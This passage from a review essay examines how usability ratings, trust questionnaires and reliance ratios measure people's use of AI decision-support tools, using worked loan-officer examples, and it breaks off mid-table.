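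Scores also depend on who gives them. Nuutinen, Hiltunen and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Healthcare Professionals’ Characteristics*, had 139 clinicians in seven countries choose treatments for older patients before and after seeing an AI tool's predictions. The clinicians then rated the tool on TAM and on a usability questionnaire. Each extra point of self-rated openness to new technology, on a five-point scale, was associated with a usefulness rating 0.61 points better, after adjustment for age, gender, education and experience with the type of patient assessment the tool uses. Age and education made no detectable difference. A team that recruits enthusiasts can expect a better score for the same software, and people who volunteer to test AI tools are probably more enthusiastic than their colleagues.

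Good ratings from small samples also appear outside medicine. In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026) watched seven people use a chatbot that recommends laptops. Participants gave it an average of 4.36 out of 5 on a shortened chatbot usability questionnaire, and six said they would use or try such an advisor. The most serious problem was the feature meant to make the advisor transparent, a button marked "Why this ranking?" It opened a chart and, on request, a table of the penalties the program had given each laptop for missing the buyer's requirements. Four participants had trouble interpreting it. One asked why the price penalty was 34% and was confused that a laptop had ranked lower because of storage, which the participant had never mentioned. Schott and colleagues did not measure whether anyone chose a suitable laptop, so the study can't show whether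 the confusion led to worse choices.

Good questionnaire scores and task times are reasonable evidence that people can operate a tool and are willing to keep using it. They don't measure how well people make decisions with the tool, and several studies have found that ratings predict this poorly.

### Where ratings and performance diverge

Users can underrate a tool that works. Herter and colleagues surveyed users of software for choosing treatments for urinary tract infections. The user enters a patient's details and sees a bar chart of how well each treatment worked for similar patients. Of 263 users, 67 answered. Among them, 67% trusted the output and 73% said they could understand how the program reached its predictions, but 66% weren't sure whether it improved patient outcomes. In a companion study of the same practices, the tool was associated with a statistically significant improvement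 in treatment success. The users' uncertainty is easy to understand, because they had completed only about eight analyses each on average, and a doctor never sees how a patient would have done on a different drug. The survey dates from 2018, and the tool's developer took part in the research.

Satisfaction can also be unrelated to the quality of the AI's work. *AI-Based EMG Reporting* (2025) describes a randomised trial of a program that helps physicians write reports on nerve and muscle tests. The physicians gave it 4.0 out of 5 for improving their reports but only 1.7 for ease of use. They blamed the low score on an awkward interface and poor integration with their other software. Their satisfaction was unrelated to how much they had to revise the program's output. In the reasoning-trace experiment, usability ratings were about the same in every group, even though people who saw the full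 trace solved fewer questions.

### The nutrition experiments

The best-known demonstration is an older study, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). It showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI was right on 75% of the meals. For twelve meals, each participant saw its answer explained with four photographs of meals it had classed as similar. For the other twelve, they saw a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Either explanation could reveal a mistake, for example when the AI misidentified churros as sweet potato fries.

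In the first version of the experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would answer. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decision the system is supposed to support. In the second, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendation and 65 saw a recommendation with explanations.

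| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: share who preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Own decisions: share who preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Own decisions: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Own decisions: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decisions: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

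People who predicted the AI's answers preferred the similar meals, while people who made their own decisions preferred the ingredient lists. A designer who relied on the proxy task of predicting answers would therefore have misjudged what users wanted. However, the people making decisions caught fewer errors with the ingredient lists they preferred.

Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. The AI was right three-quarters of the time, so the figures in the table give an overall accuracy of about 74% with similar meals (0.75 × 78 + 0.25 × 63) and 73% with ingredient lists. A researcher would see the 15-point difference only by looking separately at the cases where the AI was wrong. On average, explanations of either kind helped in this experiment. People who saw them were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only the recommendation and 46% for people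 without AI.

Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the difference. In the prediction task, people had to study the explanations, and they rated the ingredient lists as more demanding. When they made their own decisions, they could ignore the explanations, and the researchers suspect that many accepted the recommendation so they wouldn't have to work through the list. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure mental demand in the decision experiment. Each person also saw only about three wrong recommendations with each type of explanation, so the difference is roughly half an error per person. But the researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

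They also had 11 people make the decisions in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Talking through each decision may have made them reason more carefully. Schott and colleagues and Nanthakumar and colleagues both used the think-aloud method, which is standard in usability testing. If thinking aloud makes people more attentive, such tests will reveal confusing screens but may not show how readily people skip an explanation when nobody is listening.

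### What low effort can mean

Suppose two loan officers each spend two minutes on an application and report the same workload on a questionnaire. One works quickly because the screen shows the income, the repayments and the program's reasons side by side, while the other has stopped reading and clicks "accept". To tell them apart, a researcher would need cases in which the program is wrong, or a record of which documents each officer opened.

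Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) reviewed 21 studies of 2,885 health professionals in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*. The clearest benefit came from software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. In two before-and-after studies, it lowered reported effort by a pooled 1.29 standard deviations (interval 0.42 to 2.16), a large effect, though mostly among volunteers who had adopted it early. Checking a draft carefully may be easier than writing notes from scratch, but signing it unread would also reduce effort. None of the 21 studies measured how much effort people put into checking the AI's output or whether they trusted it too much, so the review can't show how much of the reduction came from skipped checks.

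High reported effort is just as hard to interpret. After one hospital introduced an AI that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, its staff's workload score rose from 43 to 57. False alarms could cause such a rise, but so could extra attention to patients who needed it. Time and reported effort also don't always change together. In a study of AI for prostate scans, reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes with no detectable change in reported workload.

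In several of the studies Strong and colleagues reviewed, interviews and observations found that AI gave clinicians new work, such as checking outputs, dealing with false positives and explaining the system to patients. An efficiency measure such as cases per hour can leave this work out, and can improve when clinicians stop doing it.

### Why usability still matters

One argument for usability testing is that a tool can't improve decisions if people don't use it. In the Dutch study, only 153 of the 263 people with access to the software (58%) ever used it, and activity was highest in the first few weeks. Fewer than half of the survey's respondents found it easy to fit into their work. Most of the practices took part because their care group, an organisation of local health providers, had joined the study, and using the software was voluntary. The users had received training, however, so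 uptake could well be lower in practices that don't offer it.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters:

average gain = share of cases in which people use the tool × gain when they use it

If a tool adds 10 percentage points of accuracy when people use it, but they use it in only 20% of cases, it raises overall accuracy by 2 points. A tool that adds 4 points and gets used in 80% of cases raises it by 3.2 points. Making a tool easier to use can therefore raise accuracy more than improving its advice.

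A decision tool needs to be usable, but measuring usability is no substitute for measuring decisions. Questionnaires help to predict how often people will use a tool, but they don't measure how much it helps them. If the advice is often wrong and people accept it anyway, greater use makes decisions worse. Choosing designs by their ratings also works against those that deliberately demand effort, which users tend to rate poorly even when the effort helps them catch mistakes.

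## Trust and reliance: what people say and what they do

A loan officer may find a program easy to use and still doubt its advice, or follow its advice every day without much faith in it. Researchers often ask people how much they trust a system, and in recent experiments the answers have been weak to moderate predictors of what those people do. Even if the answers perfectly predicted how often someone follows advice, they would not show whether that person follows the right advice.

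### Trust as an attitude

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the usual definition of trust as an attitude, not a behaviour, and adds that the person must have something to lose. Its examples come from an age of autopilots and factory controllers. After the automated navigation on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

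Lee and See place trust in a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs shape an attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. A loan officer believes that a program's recommendations have been right lately, so she expects it to help her. That expectation is trust. She plans to follow its recommendations this afternoon, and she relies on it when she accepts the first one. She may trust the program but not rely on it if a manager demands a second look or she knows the applicant well.

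The beliefs concern three aspects of the machine, which Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the program does, including how often it has been right. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the case. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the officer is using it for that. Trust that rests on only one of these can be fragile. An officer who knows only a program's record may abandon it after two bad errors, while a colleague who understands its method may see that both came from the same faulty entry. Explanations mostly describe process, and accuracy figures describe performance.

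Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability and distrust falls short of it. Trust can match capability on average but not in particular kinds of cases. Suppose the program is right about 90% of salaried applicants and 60% of self-employed ones, and two-thirds of applicants are salaried, so that it is right 80% of the time overall. An officer who expects it to be right 80% of the time on every application is calibrated to the system as a whole, but she trusts it too little on salaried applicants and too much on the self-employed. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks functional specificity, because she doesn't distinguish between what the program does well and what it does badly. Trust can also lack temporal specificity, which means it doesn't change as the program's performance changes over time. And it can have poor resolution,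 as when a large difference in capability between two programs produces only a small difference in how much she trusts them.

### How questionnaires measure trust

Trust questionnaires ask people to rate their agreement with statements about a system, and the trust score is usually an average of the ratings. The Trust in Automation questionnaire, for example, covers six aspects, according to *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026): the system's reliability, its predictability, the user's familiarity with it, the developers' intentions, the user's general tendency to trust, and overall trust in automation. Two people can therefore get the same score for different reasons. For example, one may have seen the system perform well, while the other may tend to trust in general.

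Trusting people can still be careful. Lee and See describe an experiment on monitoring automation in which people who had scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4% of the failures in one condition, while the other participants detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say this needs more research.

Researchers also edit the questionnaires to suit their experiments. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) used the Human-Computer Trust questionnaire but dropped the statements about how the system performs under different conditions, because their participants never experienced different conditions. For the same reason, they dropped a statement about information that the user enters. They also dropped the sections on understandability and personal attachment. These cuts were sensible,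 but they mean that two studies reporting a score from the same questionnaire may have used different questions.

The timing of trust questions also matters. Spillner and colleagues asked about trust once, after the last case. Srinivasan and Thomason asked for a single rating from 0 to 10 after every case. Those ratings can track changes in trust, but they cover only how helpful people think the AI is. In both studies, people rated the system as a whole. Such ratings can't show, for example, that a loan officer trusts a program too much on self-employed applicants.

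Another obstacle to using these scores to judge calibration is that trust ratings and accuracy have no common unit. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants gave the AI an average trust rating of 3.22 out of 5, and it was right on 73% of the cases. The rating alone can't show whether they trusted it too much or too little. Researchers can check whether people give higher ratings to a more accurate system than to a less accurate one, but with a single system they commonly look at behaviour instead.

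### Do explanations raise trust?

Designers often expect people to trust a system more when they can see how it works. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024, mostly on systems that don't generate text or images. The correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (0.194 in the text of the paper), with a 95% interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Squaring the correlation shows that the two measures share about 4% of their variation. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in the abstract, but it is weak by the thresholds they use in the paper.

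The studies' results also varied more than chance would explain, with about 78% of the variation coming from something other than sampling error. Atf and Lewis report a variance of 0.009 between the true correlations (a standard deviation of about 0.095). If the true correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them should lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. Explainability may therefore be almost unrelated to trust in some settings and considerably related to it in others.

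None of this shows that explanations cause trust, despite the paper's claim that explainability "does indeed bolster trust". When the same people rate how explainable a system is and how much they trust it, those who like the system may rate it highly on both. An experiment that randomly assigns people to a more or less transparent version avoids this problem.

*Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 2026), a mapping study, suggests that the research method makes a large difference. It used a language model to read 31,741 papers and record their findings as short standardised claims, such as "transparency increases trust". The effect of transparency on trust was the most common relationship, with 121 claims from 116 papers.

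| Type of evidence | Claims | Trust rises | Trust falls | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled observation, such as surveys | 103 | 94 | 7 | 2 |
| Controlled experiments | 14 | 8 | 0 | 6 |

Of the claims extracted from uncontrolled studies, 91% are that transparency raises trust, compared with 57% of those from experiments. These are counts of claims, not pooled effects, so a survey of fifty students counts as much as an experiment on a thousand doctors, and one paper can supply several claims. The language model may have misread some papers, and "no effect" may mean only that an experiment was too small to detect one. Fourteen experimental claims are too few to estimate how often transparency raises trust, but the gap is large enough that the surveys look like a poor guide.

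Individual experiments are also mixed. Fernandes and colleagues found that reasoning traces raised trust. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, explanations made no overall difference to trust. Trust was slightly higher with explanations than without among people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's (3.34 against 3.20), and slightly lower among people who saw the AI's answer immediately (3.09 against 3.25). Researchers who tested only one of these arrangements might have reported that explanations build trust, or that they damage it.

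### Why reliance doesn't follow trust

Spillner and colleagues designed their experiment partly to see how closely trust ratings match behaviour. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office. For each of 15 students, they saw grades, family background and payment records, and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also made a prediction, which was wrong for four students. About half of the 298 participants saw the AI's prediction immediately. The rest answered first, then saw it and could change their answer. Nobody learned how well they had done until the end.

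People who reported more trust agreed with the AI more often, but the correlation was only 0.25, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.35. Trust ratings accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. The correlation between trust ratings and how often people switched to the AI's answer was also 0.25. Researchers usually look for a correlation above 0.5 or 0.7 before treating two measures as measures of the same thing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a somewhat higher correlation, 0.425, between people's self-reported reliance on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations. Self-reported reliance still accounted for only about 18% of the variation.

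Part of the gap arises because agreement isn't always reliance. A loan officer who ignores a program's advice will still often agree with it if the two tend to reach the same conclusions independently. Counting only the cases where they disagreed at first removes this problem, though doing so did not raise the correlation in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues.

Another reason is that reliance depends on people's confidence in their own answer as well as their trust in the AI. An officer who thinks the program is right 80% of the time should still overrule it when she is 95% sure of her own answer, and should follow it when she has no idea. A change in her self-confidence can therefore change what she does even if her trust stays the same. The participants who felt they knew little about university life reported less trust in the AI but relied on it about as much as the others, possibly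 because they also trusted themselves less.

Workload and time pressure also affect whether people act on their trust. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust an automatic system and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on. With AI advice, time pressure often increases reliance instead, because checking the recommendation takes time. Harder tasks can also increase reliance. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe an experiment in which people explored data with an AI's suggestions, and the level of transparency made no significant difference to trust. Participants used more of the suggestions when the task was harder, even though the suggestions were less accurate.

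Risk seems to affect what people say more than what they do. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies. In one, describing a decision as high-risk lowered people's stated trust in AI relative to human advice more than it changed whose advice they took. In another, seeing the AI make mistakes reduced people's trust more than it reduced their reliance. This was the only one of the six studies to introduce errors deliberately, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. If the pattern holds, a bank that surveys its staff after a run of bad AI recommendations could conclude that they have become wary when they are still accepting the recommendations.

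Srinivasan and Thomason found a much closer link between trust and behaviour, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95. Each participant answered 30 science questions or, in a group of doctors, made 30 diagnoses. After each one, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in a simulated AI. After reporting high trust, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses on the next question, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. After reporting low trust, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

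These correlations aren't directly comparable with the 0.25 that Spillner and colleagues found. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the cases by trust rating and correlated each rating with the share of switches in its group. Averaging within groups removes most of the variation between people and between cases, so the correlation can be close to 1 even when a rating is a poor guide to any single decision. Doctors with high trust still rejected 74% of the wrong diagnoses. Feedback probably also strengthened the link between trust and switching, because participants could base their trust on the AI's record and rated that trust just before they next used the AI. Less skilled doctors may also have trusted the AI more and switched more often, which would explain some of the pattern.

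Trust seems to matter, especially when people can see how well the system is doing. But when Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer participants' trust from their behaviour alone, none of their methods could reliably identify when it was very high or very low. Researchers therefore have to ask people about their trust and observe their behaviour to measure reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes earlier findings that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gives it.

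### Three definitions of appropriate reliance

Ideally, people follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, but researchers count this in different ways. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 papers and found three approaches, which they call the traditional view (ten papers), the appropriateness view (ten) and the dominance view (two). The table shows how each view classifies the eight possible combinations of a person's first answer, the advice and the final answer.

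| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
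| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view defines reliance using only the advice and the final answer. This makes it easy to apply, but it attributes to the advice mistakes that people would have made anyway. In the top row of the table, a loan officer wrongly wants to approve an application, the program agrees, and she approves it. Under the traditional view this is over-reliance, although the program didn't change her decision. Whenever she and the program are both right from the start, it counts as appropriate reliance.

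The appropriateness view includes only cases where either the officer or the technology, but not both, was right at first, because only those cases test whether she can tell good advice from bad. The dominance view concerns whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. It distinguishes all eight combinations, but its labels can be confusing. For example, an officer who corrects her own mistake by following good advice shows "beneficial over-reliance", even though she did what she should have done under the other two views.

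Raees and Papangelis also recorded whether attempts to improve reliance had worked. Seven papers reported a positive influence, five a negative one and six no clear effect. The positive group included second opinions and cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by imposing a delay. Explanations based on similar examples or on the importance of each feature had no clear effect, nor did showing the AI's uncertainty. The negative group included task difficulty and domain knowledge, which are conditions of the decision more than designs for improving it. The tally does not account for the size of the effects or of the studies, so it supports little more than the conclusion that no method works everywhere.

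Whether a method appears to work can also depend on which errors a study counts. Thirteen of the 22 papers measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. A design that made people suspicious of all advice would look like a success in a study that measured only over-reliance. This is a concern for cognitive forcing, which *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) gives as an example of an intervention that reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

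A score for appropriate reliance, which counts both following wrong advice and rejecting right advice as errors, can rise even when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. If most advice is right, people can raise their score simply by following more of it. In an experiment on advice drawn from several types of data, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but did not help people distinguish right advice from wrong. When the advice was wrong, people correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

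### The two ratios

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed the measures behind the appropriateness view. They use two ratios, one for each kind of disagreement:

relative AI reliance = correct switches ÷ cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = correct refusals ÷ cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong

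*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses the ratios in a task about spotting deceptive reviews and explains how cases are counted. Whether a case counts in a ratio's denominator depends on the person's first answer and the AI's advice, not on the final decision. The case also counts in the numerator if the final answer is right. Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and someone who follows advice if and only if it is correct scores 1 on both. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) describe following advice in this way as the condition for complementing an AI.

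Neither ratio means much alone, because an officer who accepts every recommendation has a perfect relative AI reliance of 1 but a relative self-reliance of 0. An officer who never changes her mind has the reverse. If an officer switches at random in 70% of the cases where she and the program disagree, she will switch in about 70% of the cases where she should and keep her own answer in about 30% of the cases where she should, so her ratios will be about 0.7 and 0.3. Random switching always produces ratios that add up to about 1, so the amount by which the sum exceeds 1 is a simple measure of how well someone tells good advice from bad.

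### One hundred loan applications

Suppose two loan officers, Maria and Tom, each judge the same 100 applications, first alone and then with a program's advice. The only options are to approve or reject. In 45 cases the officer and the program are both right. In 30 only the program is right, in 15 only the officer is right, and in the remaining 10 both are wrong. Each officer is therefore right 60% of the time alone, and the program is right 75% of the time. If neither officer changes an answer that the program shares, then:

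correct decisions = 45 + 30 × relative AI reliance + 15 × relative self-reliance

Maria has ratios of 0.8 and 0.4, so she makes 45 + 24 + 6 = 75 correct decisions. Tom has ratios of 0.6 and 0.8, so he makes 45 + 18 + 12 = 75. A third officer who accepts all of the program's answers also gets 75.

| | Maria | Tom | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
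| Correct decisions | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Switches in the 45 disagreements | 33 | 21 | 45 |
| Right advice rejected, out of 75 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong advice in the final answer, out of 25 | 19 | 13 | 25 |

A study that measured only accuracy would find no difference between Tom, Maria and the officer who accepts everything. All three get 75% of cases right, up from the 60% that officers manage alone, but none achieves what Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy, because the program also gets 75% by itself. Yet Tom is much better at judging advice. His ratios add up to 1.4, Maria's to 1.2, and those of the officer who accepts everything to 1. Tom scores no higher because he is also more reluctant to switch to the program's answer, and there are twice as many cases where only the program is right as cases where only the officer is. Each time he refuses good advice, he loses some of the accuracy he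 gains by resisting bad advice.

The difference would show if the program got worse. Suppose the bank starts lending to a new kind of customer, so that now the program alone is right in 15 cases and the officer alone in 30. If each officer's ratios stay the same, Tom makes 78 correct decisions, Maria 69, and the officer who accepts everything 60. If the bank had compared only their accuracy before the change, it would not have foreseen these differences.

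The table also shows why counts of switches need careful interpretation. Maria switches more than Tom, which could mean that she is more persuadable or that she is better at recognising her own mistakes. Only the ratios show that it is mostly the former. They also make experiments on explanations easier to interpret. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included similar examples than when they showed only the importance of each feature. However, relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. The intervals are wide (0.3% to 32.9% for the increase and 1.0% to 24.6% for the decrease) and the two comparisons have different baselines, but the pattern looks more like a general readiness to follow advice than an improved ability to judge it.

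One weakness of the ratios is that they can rest on very few cases. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, the AI was wrong about four students, and people who answered first were right about two-thirds of the time. If that also held for those four students, fewer than three cases per person, on average, would have counted towards relative self-reliance. A single decision could move someone's ratio by a third or more. Researchers can pool cases from many people, but the pooled ratio doesn't show how each person relied on the AI.

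Which cases count also depends on the person's skill. An expert is initially wrong only on hard applications, where good advice may be difficult to recognise, so her relative AI reliance is calculated only from those. A novice is initially wrong on easy ones too, so a difference between their ratios may reflect the applications more than the people. Like accuracy, the ratios can be calculated only when the right answer is known. They also don't show what a person did before accepting advice, so an officer who reopened the file and one who followed a hunch can have the same scores.

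### What asking for a first answer does

Both ratios require an answer that the person gave before seeing the advice. Asking for this first answer is a form of cognitive forcing, and many researchers have expected it to make people less dependent on AI. The earlier experiments that Spillner and colleagues cite mostly support this. In one, asking first reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, and in another, veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they had to give their own reading first.

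Spillner and colleagues found the opposite. The odds that a participant accepted wrong advice were about 58% higher among people who had already answered alone. The researchers had expected that bored participants might stick with their first answers, which would have made over-reliance look lower. Instead, people who had spent time on a case seemed more open to the AI's advice. The design may have contributed, since people who are shown a contrary opinion and then asked the same question again can take that as a hint to reconsider.

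One reason for caution is that everyone saw the same 15 students, so the result depends on four wrong predictions. If two of them looked especially plausible to someone who had just studied the record, the same experiment with different students could have turned out differently. The earlier studies also used different tasks and participants. It seems safest to conclude that asking for a first answer can change how much people rely on advice, but nobody can yet predict in which direction. This makes the ratios hard to apply to the many real systems that don't ask for a first answer.

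Researchers could estimate the ratios without asking anyone for a first answer, by giving one group no advice and another the advice from the start. In the example of the hundred applications, the program is wrong on 25. On those cases, officers without advice would be right 60% of the time, and officers who rely on it as Maria does would be right 24% of the time. Dividing 24 by 60 gives 0.4, her relative self-reliance. On the 75 cases where the program is right, officers without advice would again be right 60% of the time and officers like Maria 92%. The advice has removed 32 of the 40 percentage points of error, so her relative AI reliance is 0.8. The method works only if the two groups are equally skilled and people rarely abandon an answer that the program shares. It also yields only group averages, so the bank couldn't use it to find out whether a particular officer relies on the program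 as Maria does or as Tom does.

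## The argument that these measures miss self-regulation

The reliance ratios leave out what a person did before she settled on an answer, such as which documents she opened, when she decided she had seen enough, and whether she noticed that she was guessing. Psychologists use the term self-regulation for how people monitor their own search and reasoning and change them in response. Quan and Chin (2026) argue in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* that researchers have mainly framed decision support in terms of transparency, usability or trust, and that researchers know much less about how people "organize, regulate, and terminate" their search for information.

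The argument needs four premises:

- Researchers who study AI advice mostly study transparency, usability and trust.
- In many decisions, people have to find the evidence themselves and choose when to stop looking.
- Measures of transparency, usability and trust don't show how well people do this.
- It matters how well they do it.

Quan and Chin state the first two premises openly and assume the others. The premise about finding evidence is the easiest to accept. In a typical decision trial, all the facts appear on one screen, but a working loan officer has to decide whether to spend time phoning an employer or asking for another bank statement. Doctors face the same problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centered design and evaluation of AI-empowered clinical decision support systems*, describe clinicians who needed help deciding whether to treat a patient now or "wait and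 see", but whose tools predicted only what would happen if they treated now.

### What the cited reviews show

The three reviews that Quan and Chin cite for their description of the field support it only in part. One of them, a survey by Lai and colleagues, lists 27 papers that measured accuracy or error rates, 17 that measured time on the task, and 15 that asked people how much they trusted the AI. Taken literally, the claim that the field is mainly about transparency, usability and trust is wrong, because accuracy is the most common outcome. Quan and Chin more or less concede this when they write in their introduction that earlier work has largely tried to improve final decisions. It would be more accurate to say that researchers measure how decisions turn out and what people think of the system, but seldom what people do before they decide.

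Lai and colleagues give that version of the argument good support. They found only a few studies of cognitive forcing and other features that change how people think through a case, but those studies suggested that such features matter a great deal, including for how people use explanations and other information about the model. They also suspect that researchers' habit of testing people on isolated trials has skewed which kinds of help they try, and they urge the field to study the entire decision process.

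Wang and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of AI tools for clinicians. Fifteen examined user experience, most often satisfaction, and only seven tested whether the tool was effective. The high share examining user experience is weak evidence for Quan and Chin, because it was almost guaranteed: Wang and colleagues sought studies of users' needs and experiences and excluded purely technical papers. The details of individual studies are more informative. Some counted the clicks a clinician needed to finish a task to measure ease of use, but a record of clicks could also show what clinicians looked up and in what order. In another study, a disagreement with the AI could prompt clinicians to look at the patient again or gather more information. Wang and colleagues list this among the benefits clinicians perceived, but none of the outcome measures they describe would capture it.

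The remaining review, *From Explainable to Interactive AI* (Raees, Meijerink and colleagues, 2024), examined 54 studies, 39 of which focused on improving user experience. Its main criticism concerns a different gap, which is that people have too little control over the AI. Only three of the studies let users actively change how it works. But control over a program is different from control over one's own thinking. A loan officer could adjust every weight in a model and still stop reading too early. Of the 54 studies, 21 offered theoretical proposals instead of a working system or prototype, so they provide little evidence about what experimenters measure.

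Related research exists, but it seems not to have been used to evaluate AI advice. Quan and Chin mention a 1986 model by Moore and Whinston in which a decision support system recommends what to look up next and when to stop, and psychologists have studied for decades how people sample information. Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2024) similarly write in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* that researchers in human-computer interaction have considered how people monitor and control their own thinking mainly in computer science education.

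### Monitoring and control

The argument draws on research on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. The developmental psychologist John Flavell popularised the idea in the late 1970s while studying how children become aware of their own minds. Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens then separated two levels of thought. At the object level, a person perceives, remembers, classifies and decides. At the meta level, she monitors how that work is going and controls it by acting on her assessment. A loan officer reading a bank statement is working at the object level. She is monitoring when she realises that she hasn't understood it, and exercising control when she rereads it.

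Self-regulation can fail because a person doesn't notice her confusion or because she doesn't act on it. An officer who doesn't notice that she is confused has no reason to reread. One who does notice may still carry on if she has thirty applications left. Both make the same mistake, but a warning that she seems unsure would help only the first officer.

Barry Zimmerman, an educational psychologist, applied similar ideas to students. In his account of self-regulated learning, students set goals, track their progress and change their methods when they fall short. Quan and Chin's assistant is based on this theory and asks people what they still need to know before they go on. Rakefet Ackerman and Valerie Thompson extended the ideas of monitoring and control from memory and learning to reasoning, under the name meta-reasoning. On their account, an answer comes with a feeling of how likely it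 is to be right. People keep thinking when that feeling is weak and stop when it is strong, whether or not the answer is correct.

That feeling partly depends on how easy the information is to process. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe evidence that people think less about material they find easy. This could be a particular problem with chatbots, because a language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. A reader who takes the smoothness as a sign of understanding may stop checking too soon.

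Tankelevitch and colleagues compare using generative AI to managing a team. A manager has to know what she wants, divide it into tasks, judge what comes back and decide what to delegate in the first place. Each of these involves both monitoring and control:

| Stage | Monitoring | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a request | Do I know what I want from this? | Break the task into parts |
| Judging the answer | Could I tell if this were wrong? | Check it, or ask in a different way |
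| Deciding whether to use AI | Would I do this better myself? | Change which tasks go to the AI |

Tankelevitch and colleagues argue from earlier research and don't test whether people who monitor themselves well make better decisions with AI. They also call all of these difficulties usability challenges, which complicates Quan and Chin's contrast. If usability means how well people can do a task with a system, it includes judging the output, which the standard questionnaires don't cover. The dispute is therefore more about how narrowly researchers have measured usability than about whether it matters.

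### Two loan officers with the same scores

An invented example shows how the usual measures could all miss a difference in self-regulation. Two loan officers, Nadia and Ben, each judge 100 applications. They read a one-page summary of each application and give a first answer. They then see the program's recommendation and its confidence, and can click to open the applicant's full file. As in the earlier example with Maria and Tom, the officer and the program are both right in 45 cases, only the program is right in 30, only the officer is right in 15, and both are wrong in 10.

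Whenever the program disagrees with her, Nadia reads the file. She then gets the right answer in 24 of the 30 cases where only the program was right and in 12 of the 15 where only she was. Ben never reads the file. He switches to the program's answer if it is more than 80% confident and otherwise keeps his own. The program is that confident in 24 of the 30 cases where only it is right and in 3 of the 15 where only he is. So Ben also gets the right answer in 24 of the first group and 12 of the second.

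Each of them makes 81 correct decisions (45 + 24 + 12), six more than the program would make alone. Both have a relative AI reliance and a relative self-reliance of 0.8. Suppose they also give the program the same ratings for trust, transparency and usability. Their times match too, because Ben answers emails while his cases are open. By every measure described so far, they are equally good at using the program.

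Changing the conditions would separate them:

| Correct decisions out of 100 | Nadia | Ben |
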